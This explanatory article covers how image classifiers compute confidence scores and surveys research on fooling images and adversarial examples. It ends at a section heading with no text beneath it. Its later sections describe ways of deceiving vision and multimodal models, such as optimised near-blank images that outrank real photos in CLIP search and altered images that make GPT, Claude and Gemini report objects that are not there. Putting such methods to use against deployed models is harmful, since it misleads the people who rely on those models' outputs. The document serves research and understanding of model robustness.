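# Artifacts in images optimised against image classifiers, and what a classifier's confidence score is worth

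## How an image classifier turns pixels into a confidence score

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each label in a fixed list, such as "fox", "badger" and "deer". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants, called weights, used in that arithmetic. The top score usually appears as a percentage, and people tend to read "fox, 99%" as near-certainty that the picture shows a fox.

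Researchers can also use a trained network to create an image, starting from random noise and adjusting it a little at a time to raise the score for a chosen label. The score can come close to 100% while the image still looks to people like static or a tiled pattern. Researchers call this a fooling image. What such images reveal about a classifier, and what the score is worth, depend on how the network calculates the score.

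### From pixels to logits

ResNet-50 is a convenient example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using 1,000 labels. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.

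The first step is a convolution, which uses small blocks of weights called kernels. In ResNet-50's first layer, each kernel measures 7 pixels by 7 pixels by 3 colours, so it has 147 weights. The network lays the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the kernel. The network then slides the kernel along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is called a channel. The first layer has 64 kernels and moves each one two pixels at a time, which gives 64 channels of 112 by 112. The network learns the kernels' patterns during training. According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, first-layer kernels often come to match edges at a particular angle or pairs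 of opposed colours, while deeper layers tend to match larger structures such as eyes and letters.

After a convolution, the network sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The network then shrinks the grid by pooling. It keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again moving two positions at a time, which leaves 56 by 56 positions. Pooling preserves a strong match but loses its exact position.

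Another 48 convolutional layers follow, in 16 blocks. Each block adds its result to its own input. Kaiming He and colleagues found that this shortcut made very deep networks easier to train. The grid shrinks to 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the number of channels grows to 2,048. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, reducing the whole photograph to 2,048 numbers. Each number measures how strongly a learned pattern appeared on average, and only indirectly reflects where it appeared. For each label, the network has one weight per channel. It multiplies each channel's average by its weight and adds the results to get the logit, the raw score for that label, which can be any number, positive or negative.

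Vision transformers, which Li and colleagues describe as having taken over from convolutional networks since 2021, compute the logits differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into squares of, for instance, 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers (a vector) and adds a second vector that marks its position. The network also adds one extra vector, the class token, that belongs to no square. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights that depend on the image. Opposite corners can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas a first-layer kernel in ResNet-50 covers only 7 by 7 pixels. The network computes the logits from the final state of the class token. A transformer of this kind has to learn most of what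 a convolutional network has built in about neighbouring pixels. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested were a few points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

### From logits to a percentage

Both kinds of network usually end with the same formula, softmax, which turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

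softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph the logits 4 for "fox", 1 for "badger" and 0 for "deer". Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the softmax value for "fox" is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. The classifier's confidence is the largest softmax value, which here is the 94% for "fox".

Suppose a second photograph gets the logits 1, −2 and −3. Every logit, including the one for "fox", is 3 lower than for the first photograph, but the confidence is still 94%. Subtracting 3 from each logit divides every exponential by the same factor, about 20, and the factor cancels. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* makes the general point that only differences between logits affect the confidence.

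Multiplying the logits, however, does change the confidence. Tripling the first set to 12, 3 and 0 raises it from 94% to about 99.99%, although the labels keep their order. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the top label and never lowers its softmax value, because the gaps between logits widen. Scaling the values of a real photograph can have a similar effect. In a demonstration from *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017), VGG-16, an older convolutional network, gave one ImageNet picture a confidence of 92%. Multiplying all the image's values by 0.7 lowered the confidence to 88%, and multiplying them by 1.3 raised it to 97%. The paper's claim that a larger input always brings higher confidence is too strong, because most networks also add constants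 in each layer that do not grow with the image. But the example is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence tracks how much of the animal is visible.

The analysis in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) shows that the scale of the logits can even decide which of two images gets the higher confidence. For example, an image with logits 10, 8.5 and 0 has a confidence of 82%, while one with logits 2, 0 and 0 has 79%. Tripling all the logits reverses the order, giving the first image 98.9% and the second 99.5%. Accuracy is the same at either scale, and there is no natural scale to use.

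Confidence also depends on the list of labels. Removing "badger" from the list in the first example raises the confidence in "fox" from 94% to 98%, although the photograph is the same. A picture of a bicycle also gets three percentages that sum to 100, because the list has no entry for "none of these". With 1,000 labels, the top label's logit must be about 11.5 higher than the other 999, if those are equal, to reach 99% confidence; with three labels, a lead of 5.3 is enough. Confidence therefore measures one label's lead over the others on the list, not the amount of evidence in the image.

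Some classifiers, such as a filter that blocks one kind of picture, make a single yes-or-no decision. They typically convert the logit z to a score with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is softmax with two labels and the second logit held at 0. A logit of 4.6 gives a score of 99%. Where several tags can apply to one picture, designers give each tag its own sigmoid, so an image can score 99% for both "fox" and "snow".

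### What training asks of the score

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the softmax value of the correct label. For the photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.07 if it shows a fox and 3.07 if it shows a badger. Each training step changes the weights to raise the correct label's logit and lower every other label's logit in proportion to that label's softmax value.

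This gives some reason to treat the result as a probability. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurred photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The average loss is smallest when the model outputs exactly those percentages. But once a network labels all its training images correctly, larger logits keep reducing the loss without changing any answers. In the fox example, tripling the logits reduces the loss from 0.07 to 0.0001 if the label is right and raises it from 3.07 to 9 if the label is wrong. When no training errors remain, only the reduction applies. Only measurement can show whether the network's percentages match its accuracy on new photographs, a property called calibration.

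Even a perfect classifier would tell us only how probable each label is for a given image, not how likely that image is to occur. It learns p(label given image), which makes it a discriminative model. A generative model learns p(image), the probability of the image itself, or the joint probability of image and label. For example, if fox and badger are the only labels and are equally common, a strange image might turn up once in a billion fox photographs and once in a hundred billion badger photographs. The correct value of p(fox given image) would then be about 99%, even though the image is extremely unusual for either animal.

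Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used one network both to classify images and to estimate their relative probability, p(image). They took the sum of the exponentials, the bottom line of the softmax formula, as the relative measure of p(image). For the two fox photographs above, the sums are 58.3 and 2.9, so the first would count as 20 times as likely as the second, a difference that softmax discards. An ordinary classifier's sums can't be read this way, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the sum but not the loss. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore had to add a second training objective for p(image). Their network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, against 95.8% for a conventional network. By their figures, 2.2 of the 2.9 points lost came from removing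 a normalisation step from the architecture, so the generative training itself reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Running the network backwards

Training a network involves calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Carrying the same calculation one step further back, to the input image, gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value. For ResNet-50, this produces 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A researcher can use the sign of each number to decide whether to raise or lower that value.

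Activation maximisation puts this to use. The researcher freezes the weights, picks a unit (a neuron or channel inside the network, or one of its output scores) and repeats one update:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image, f is the unit's response, ∂f/∂x is the gradient of that response with respect to the pixels, and η is a small number that sets the step size. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) took 1,000 such steps per image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with some additions to make the images more legible.

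The method goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They studied hidden-layer units in small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. After each step they rescaled the pixel values to keep the image's overall magnitude fixed, because otherwise a unit's response could grow just because the pixel values did. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to image classifiers.

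It matters whether f is a label's logit or its softmax value. In the fox example, raising the "fox" logit from 4 to 5 lifts confidence from 94% to 97.6%. Lowering the "badger" and "deer" logits by 1 each has the same effect on confidence without making the image more fox-like. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised logits for this reason. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), also got better-looking images from logits, though they acknowledged that the reason may simply be that softmax is harder to optimise. With either target, the bare update has no term that favours images resembling photographs.

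### Four meanings of "99% confident"

Suppose a classifier attached to a wildlife camera reports "fox, 99%". Literally, this means that softmax assigned "fox" 99% of the total across all labels. This is true by definition, and anyone with the logits can check it by arithmetic.

Many readers will instead read this score as a long-run frequency, meaning that about 99 in every 100 images with this score show a fox. That claim is about a collection of images, so checking it requires many photographs with known true labels, and the result can change with the collection.

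An ordinary classifier does not learn p(image), the probability density over images, so its score does not show whether an image is typical of the training data, though some people may read it that way. Even a good model of p(image) would not be enough to establish this, because, as Grathwohl and colleagues point out, a point can have high density and still lie in a region so small that real samples almost never fall there.

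The most natural reading of the high score is probably that the classifier recognised the fox, rather than responding to something that often appears with foxes. Checking this requires changing the picture, for instance by removing the fox and leaving its surroundings.

The four do not always occur together. If every fox in the training photographs stands in snow and no other animal does, a classifier that responds only to snow may be right 99 times in 100 on new pictures from the same cameras without recognising any foxes. Given an empty snowfield, it will score "fox" just as far ahead of the other labels. Another classifier might identify a fox on a kitchen table from the fox itself, even though its training set contained nothing like that scene.

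## Fooling images, adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes

A classifier can label a photograph of an empty snowfield "fox" with 99% confidence, even though nobody designed the picture to fool it. A patch of optimised static can get the same score, and so can a photograph of a badger after someone has changed its pixel values by amounts too small to see. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the image started as, how far it ended up from real photographs, and what people see in it. The score doesn't provide any of this information.

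### Three kinds of confident error

An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer on an unaltered photograph. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected clear photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet labels, ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them, and discarded every picture for which either version chose the correct label or gave it more than 15% confidence. Then they picked clear examples by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs.

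The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students on the project could label about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to select the photographs, labelled about 2% correctly. The set holds only pictures that ResNet-50 had failed on, so this figure does not estimate DenseNet-121's accuracy on photographs in general. Many of the errors make some sense. Classifiers tended to label pictures containing snow "shovel" and pictures containing hummingbird feeders "hummingbird". Other errors are harder to explain, such as labelling pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

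An adversarial example is a photograph that the classifier labelled correctly until someone altered it, too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported such images in deep networks and named them. They searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make a network mislabel an image. Networks with a different design or different training images also mislabelled many of the altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the changes "small but intentionally worst-case". Random noise of the same size seldom changes the label. In their best-known example, the network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that people cannot see.

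A fooling image starts as noise, a blank canvas or a mathematical pattern. It ends far from any photograph, and people do not recognise in it the object the classifier names. This last condition is not enough to define a fooling image, because people don't see a gibbon in the panda picture either. The condition also holds for ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 photographs of things that none of ImageNet's 1,000 labels cover, such as a *Tyrannosaurus*. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these photographs because ResNet-50 gave them high confidence. A classifier limited to those labels must mislabel them, but it could do so with low confidence. They still count as ordinary mistakes, because they are unaltered photographs of things people can see clearly.

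### Cases that strain the definitions

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term "fooling image". One of its pictures is an abstract pattern with the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, labels it "starfish" with at least 99.6% confidence. People who see the picture without the label would probably not name a starfish, but people who know the label can see the reason for it. So the pattern counts as a fooling image if people are asked to name what it shows, but it is a doubtful example if they are asked to match it to a label.

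Another of their images, labelled "chain-link fence", does look like a chain-link fence. An optimiser made it from scratch and the classifier's confidence is very high, but the label is right, so it is not an error. The same holds for many pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred abstract patterns by choosing the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for these was often close to the name the breeder had given. An artificial image with a high score is therefore not necessarily a fooling image, and somebody has to check whether people see the labelled object in it.

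Unaltered photographs can also be hard to categorise. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defines a "natural adversarial image" as a misclassified photograph that an imperceptible change would correct. Like an adversarial example, such a picture lies just on the wrong side of a boundary between labels, but no one altered it to put it there. Judged by its starting point, it is an ordinary mistake. The photographs in ImageNet-A are called "natural adversarial examples", but they need not lie near a boundary. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) suggests that they contain textures typical of other labels.

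Searching 81,413 dragonfly photographs for failures is a kind of optimisation, but it can only find pictures that already exist, so a classifier in daily use will receive similar ones even without an attacker.

*GHOST* (2025) may present the hardest case to classify. It starts from an image and uses an image generator to make a natural-looking variant. The variant still lacks a chosen object but contains subtle cues that lead multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, to report the object. The method succeeded in more than 28% of attempts. The resulting image is close to real photographs, like an ordinary mistake, and optimised, like an adversarial example, but the change need not be invisible. Describing such an image by all three criteria is better than forcing it into one class.

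### Evolving images for LeNet and AlexNet

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. They used LeNet, which reads handwritten MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which got 42.6% of its test photographs wrong.

They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output scores and no gradient. The program keeps the best image found so far for each label. At each step it picks one of these images at random, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any label than that label's current best image, it replaces it. An image that began as a candidate for one label can therefore become the best image for another.

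The program stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that starts random and changes independently of its neighbours, so the images look like television static. The indirect encoding stores a small pattern-producing network, built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One change to the network can alter the whole picture. Sines repeat a motif and Gaussians mirror it, so these images tend to be repetitive and symmetrical.

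On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. The patterned images were still related to their digits, as those for "1" tended to have vertical bars and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Fooling images were harder to evolve for ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had images that scored 99% or more. Images made by pattern-producing networks reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on 50,000 real ImageNet photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when it was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The typical patterned fooling image scored about as high as a photograph that AlexNet had labelled correctly, so no confidence threshold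 could have accepted the photographs and rejected the patterns.

High-confidence fooling images were hardest to produce for the 130 or so dog and cat labels. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of these animals than of most other things, and may have learned to recognise them better. Or softmax may keep the confidence scores down, because a pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the one for "Blenheim spaniel" too, so neither scores much higher than the other. They did not test which explanation is right.

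They also used gradient ascent on the softmax value, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. This produced images that scored 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both sets of evolved images. Three different searches had now found high-scoring images, so the effect could not be specific to evolutionary search. Their leading hypothesis was that a discriminative model assigns each label a region of possible images much larger than the part its training photographs occupy, and that confidence can be high deep inside that region.

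### Other networks, ensembles and repeated motifs

Some fooling images get the same label from a second network, which suggests that they don't depend only on quirks of the first network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved 1,000 patterned images for each. On average, the other copy gave 64.4% of the images the same top label, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. But only 6.1% of the images got that label with at least 99% confidence from both copies. For two copies of LeNet, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, about a fifth of the images kept their label.

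The label transfers to other networks much better than the confidence does. This suggests that the images contain something that several networks associate with the label, and that the final increase in confidence towards 99% depends more on the particular network.

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against three architectures at once, using the mean of their three scores as the target. After 4,000 generations, the evolutionary search had found images with a mean of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels, which requires a score of at least 70% from each network. The median over all labels was 65.2%, so the ensemble made the search harder but did not prevent it.

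Many of the patterned images repeat one motif. Pattern-producing networks do this readily, so the repetition might have had nothing to do with AlexNet. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand. The confidence fell slightly for many images, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. The researchers concluded that classifiers tend to learn parts of objects more than the arrangement of the whole. The experiment supports this only weakly, because most of the score remained with fewer copies.

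### Retraining on the images that succeeded

An obvious remedy is to train the network to recognise fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training set under an extra label, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then evolved new images to fool that network.

The remedy failed with digits, even when the cycle continued to a fifteenth network, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence was 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but above 97% for all the others, including 99.15% for the fifteenth.

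Retraining seemed to make the ImageNet network harder to fool. Adding 9,000 fooling images to the training set, about seven times the number of photographs that a normal label has, reduced the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network's error rate on ordinary photographs remained at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the retrained network 70 patterned images from Picbreeder that people could recognise, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had at least partly learned to reject the style of pattern-producing networks, which is easy to tell from photographs. The fall to 11.7% is therefore weak evidence about images made in other ways. Style is probably much less useful for telling fooling images from real digits, which are also simple strokes on a plain background.

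### Can people guess the label?

All of this assumes that people do not see what the label names. Zhou and Firestone (2019) pointed out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that researchers had seldom tested that assumption. They told online participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the machine's labels. Seven of their eight experiments began with 200 participants each, and the other began with 400.

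In the first experiment, participants saw 48 patterned fooling images from the 2014 work. For each image, they chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel" for a golden blob, 91% of participants beat chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% beat chance. Another group simply answered the question "What is this?" from the same list, with similar results. With eight images of coloured static, 81% of participants matched images to labels better than chance.

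Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way these figures count agreement. In the 48-label experiments, a participant counted as agreeing with the machine after matching it on only two of the 48 images. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this method. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 images, and a few images, such as the chain-link fence, accounted for much of the remaining agreement.

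Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments, the first of which varied the alternative labels. AlexNet labels one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as "volcano". Participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape. Over ten such images, they agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When the three alternatives were random, agreement was 49.8%. The researchers had picked the competing labels by eye to be tempting, so the test that produced the lower figure was deliberately hard. But AlexNet had ranked its own label above all 999 others, including the tempting ones, with more than 99% confidence.

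Agreement also depended on how the images were made. Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to generate new static images for AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked participants to pick which of three matched a label. Participants performed at chance overall and did not reliably beat chance on any single image. Another experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had given the same label. When people chose between competing labels, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance.

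Zhou and Firestone had conceded that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can say that the cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick the best label on its list. This difference is a good explanation of why a golden blob is labelled "bagel", but it does not explain the 99% confidence score. A classifier could express the same resemblance by dividing its score between "bagel", "pretzel" and other round golden things. The competing-label experiment suggests that people do something like that.

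The results of the two groups are compatible. Many patterned fooling images contain a real cue, such as a colour or a curve, that lets people narrow the choice to a handful of labels. The networks assign near-certainty to one label based on the same cue, perhaps along with others that people ignore. Some images that look like static contain no cue that people can use.

Something similar may be true of adversarial examples. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the tiny changes that several networks produce for the same photograph. Averaging reduces what is specific to each network and reveals shapes that people can identify, in one case a frog that nobody would notice in a single altered photograph.

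### Fooling images in 2025 and 2026

AlexNet was already old when many of these experiments took place, and newer networks might not have the same problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both kinds of evolution on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With the original settings, they got median confidence scores on AlexNet of 90.8% for patterns and 25.9% for static, close to the first study's 88.1% and 21.6%. They then allowed 50,000 trial images per label, up from 2,000 for patterns and 8,000 for static.

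They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black canvas, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 labels for each method after 50,000 trials per label.

| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved static | Single changes to a black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
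| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

AlexNet's low score for static in 2014 seems to have been due more to a short search than to any resistance in the network. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with both static and single changes. The black-canvas search changed only 1.25% of the pixels for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, so the finished images are almost entirely black. Some searches failed, which the medians don't show. ResNet-50's mean confidence with the black-canvas search was 79.5%, well below the median.

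Gupta and colleagues also tested retraining and found it offered little protection. With three times as many trials, the single-change search reached a median of 99.7% on the retrained ResNet-50. The exception was evolved static, which fell from 79.5% to 2.6% on the same network. The team retrained only the last layer, so their result does not show that training a whole network on such images would fail.

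Images similar to fooling images can also be made for models that have no fixed list of labels, such as CLIP. CLIP uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a caption into a vector. Its score is the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way. Image search can rank pictures by this score, although it is not a confidence. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, optimised one unrecognisable image for the titles of ten famous artworks at once. It scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title, while the real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles.

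In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues adapted the single-change search to CLIP and to DINOv3, a recent network trained on images without text. Starting from a white image, they changed an average of 0.29% of the colour values for CLIP. The resulting images had a mean similarity of 0.33 to captions such as "a photo of a" followed by an ImageNet label, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same things. The intended caption ranked first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The same number of random changes left the ranking near chance. Because DINOv3 has no captions, they used the average vector of real photographs with each label as the target. The right label ranked first in 85.8% of cases.

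These nearly blank images can outrank real photographs in search results. When Gupta and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them into 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, the image made for a label came first in 32.1% of searches for that label. However, compression, cropping, blurring or resizing spoils them, and they transfer poorly even between two versions of CLIP that cut the image into squares of different sizes. Blending one with a real photograph of its target often gave a lower score than either had alone, which is evidence against the idea that it is a faint version of a real photograph.

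For large multimodal models, the evidence on adversarial examples is better than that on fooling images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) includes an altered photograph of a motorboat in which GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all reported sheep, usually in or behind some vehicle. Gupta and colleagues give one example that starts from a blank canvas. They optimised a nearly black image so that BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, would match it to the text of a chest X-ray report, and BiomedCLIP ranked it above 500 real X-rays. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal model, whether the image was a lung X-ray, the model answered that it was a black image with no diagnostic content. But they had not optimised the image against Qwen3-VL-8B, so a different nearly black image might still fool it.

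## Why optimised images fill with noise and repeated motifs

Optimised images tend to go wrong in similar ways. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) lists extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Such a pattern is an artifact if it comes from the optimisation, the objective or the architecture rather than from the thing the label names. The learned weights can also contribute, so it is not always clear how much of a pattern is an artifact.

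Noise and repeated motifs often appear together but have different causes. Noise here means sharp changes in colour or brightness from one pixel to the next, which researchers call high-frequency detail. Gradual changes, such as a slow fade across a sky, are low-frequency.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple classifier calculates its "fox" score as one weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture. The values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255. To raise the score, an optimiser can raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score up, and none cancels another. If each value changes by ε, the weights have a mean absolute size of m, and there are n values, the score rises by εmn. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01,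 this gives:

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

Nobody would see a change of 1/255 in each pixel value. But if every weight has a size of 0.01, such changes can together raise a label's logit by 5.9 when the sign of each one is chosen to raise it. If three labels started with equal logits, this would lift one label's softmax value from 33% to about 99.5%. With 1,000 equal logits, a label would need a lead of 11.5 to reach 99%, and changes of 2/255 would give it a lead of 11.8. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, so random changes of 1/255 typically move the logit by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than 5.9.

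Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation for adversarial examples, pointing out that the total can grow with the number of inputs while the limit on each change stays fixed. The total grows more slowly if models with more inputs have smaller weights. The 0.01 above is only an illustration. The explanation also applies to fooling images, because an optimiser that starts from a blank canvas can exploit the same sum.

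A single weighted sum trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that increased the model's error raised the rate to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. The added pattern consists of the sign of each weight, and it looked unrelated to 3s and 7s to people. The model has no kernels, pooling or hidden layers, so an unrecognisable pattern can arise without them.

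Many deep networks behave like a single weighted sum of the pixels when the image changes only slightly. Setting negative values to zero keeps the calculation linear until some value crosses zero, and max pooling keeps it linear until a different position has the largest value. Within that range, the gradient gives each pixel's weight in the logit. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel of MNIST digits once, by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient. A network built from linear pieces got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

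The linear pieces are smaller than this explanation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces them along lines leading away from an image. The line towards the adversarial example crossed more boundaries between pieces than a line in a random direction, and the original image and the adversarial example lay in different pieces. A calculation like the one above is therefore not exact for a deep network. This matters less for activation maximisation, which recalculates the gradient after every small step and so needs the linear approximation to hold for only one step at a time.

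Many small changes can add up to a large effect, but this doesn't explain why the changes look like static. If neighbouring pixels had similar weights, the changes would still add up, but they would form smooth blobs. Something else must make the gradient vary sharply between neighbouring pixels.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Optimised images fill with noise and repeated motifs partly because of how convolutional networks shrink an image. When the gradient travels back through a convolution, each output position passes a contribution to every pixel the kernel covered there, and each pixel's gradient is the sum of these contributions. For example, a kernel three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each receive two contributions, but pixel 4 receives only one.

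In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others only one. The strong and weak gradients form a checkerboard-like pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that this happens whenever the kernel's width is not a multiple of its stride. ResNet-50's first layer has kernels seven pixels wide with a stride of 2, so away from the edges a pixel receives between 9 and 16 contributions from each channel, depending only on its position. Training could in principle produce weights that even this out, but this is difficult in practice.

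Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. It outputs only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the whole gradient goes back to that value's position. These positions depend on the image, which makes the pattern irregular. Average pooling instead divides the gradient equally among all positions in the neighbourhood.

Odena and colleagues showed that such patterns can pass from a gradient into a finished image. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and learns from the gradients of a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the pattern was very mild.

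Odena and colleagues found similar evidence with DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever patterns a network's layers respond to in a picture. The artifacts were severe when the network stayed in the same position relative to the picture, and weaker when the network's position shifted at each step. A pattern that belonged to the depicted object would not depend on how the network's grid lined up with the pixels. They suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, but did not test this.

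*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of a trained ResNet-50, an untrained one, and a version with average pooling in place of max pooling and strided convolutions. In the trained network, high-frequency detail rose sharply at each stage where the grid changed size. The untrained network had almost the same profile, so training was not needed to produce the effect. The version with average pooling had much less high-frequency detail, although some remained.

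The results were similar for VGG-16. Max pooling that moved one position at a time added less high-frequency detail than pooling with a stride of 2, but a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2. Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from gradients and found that the filtered gradients still predicted the network's response to small image changes well. An optimiser that follows the unfiltered gradient will draw fine detail into the image, but much of that detail may therefore be a by-product of the architecture and have little to do with what the network responds to in photographs.

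Taking a gradient may itself favour rapid variation. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so a ripple in the score that is ten times as rapid as another of the same height contributes ten times as much to the gradient. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links it to grainy gradients, particularly in networks that set negative values to zero. But the mathematics alone does not explain the grain, because it describes ripples in how the score responds as an image changes, which are different from fine detail within the image.

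None of this is needed to explain the images evolved with the direct encoding, which looked like static from the start.

### What training contributes to the noise

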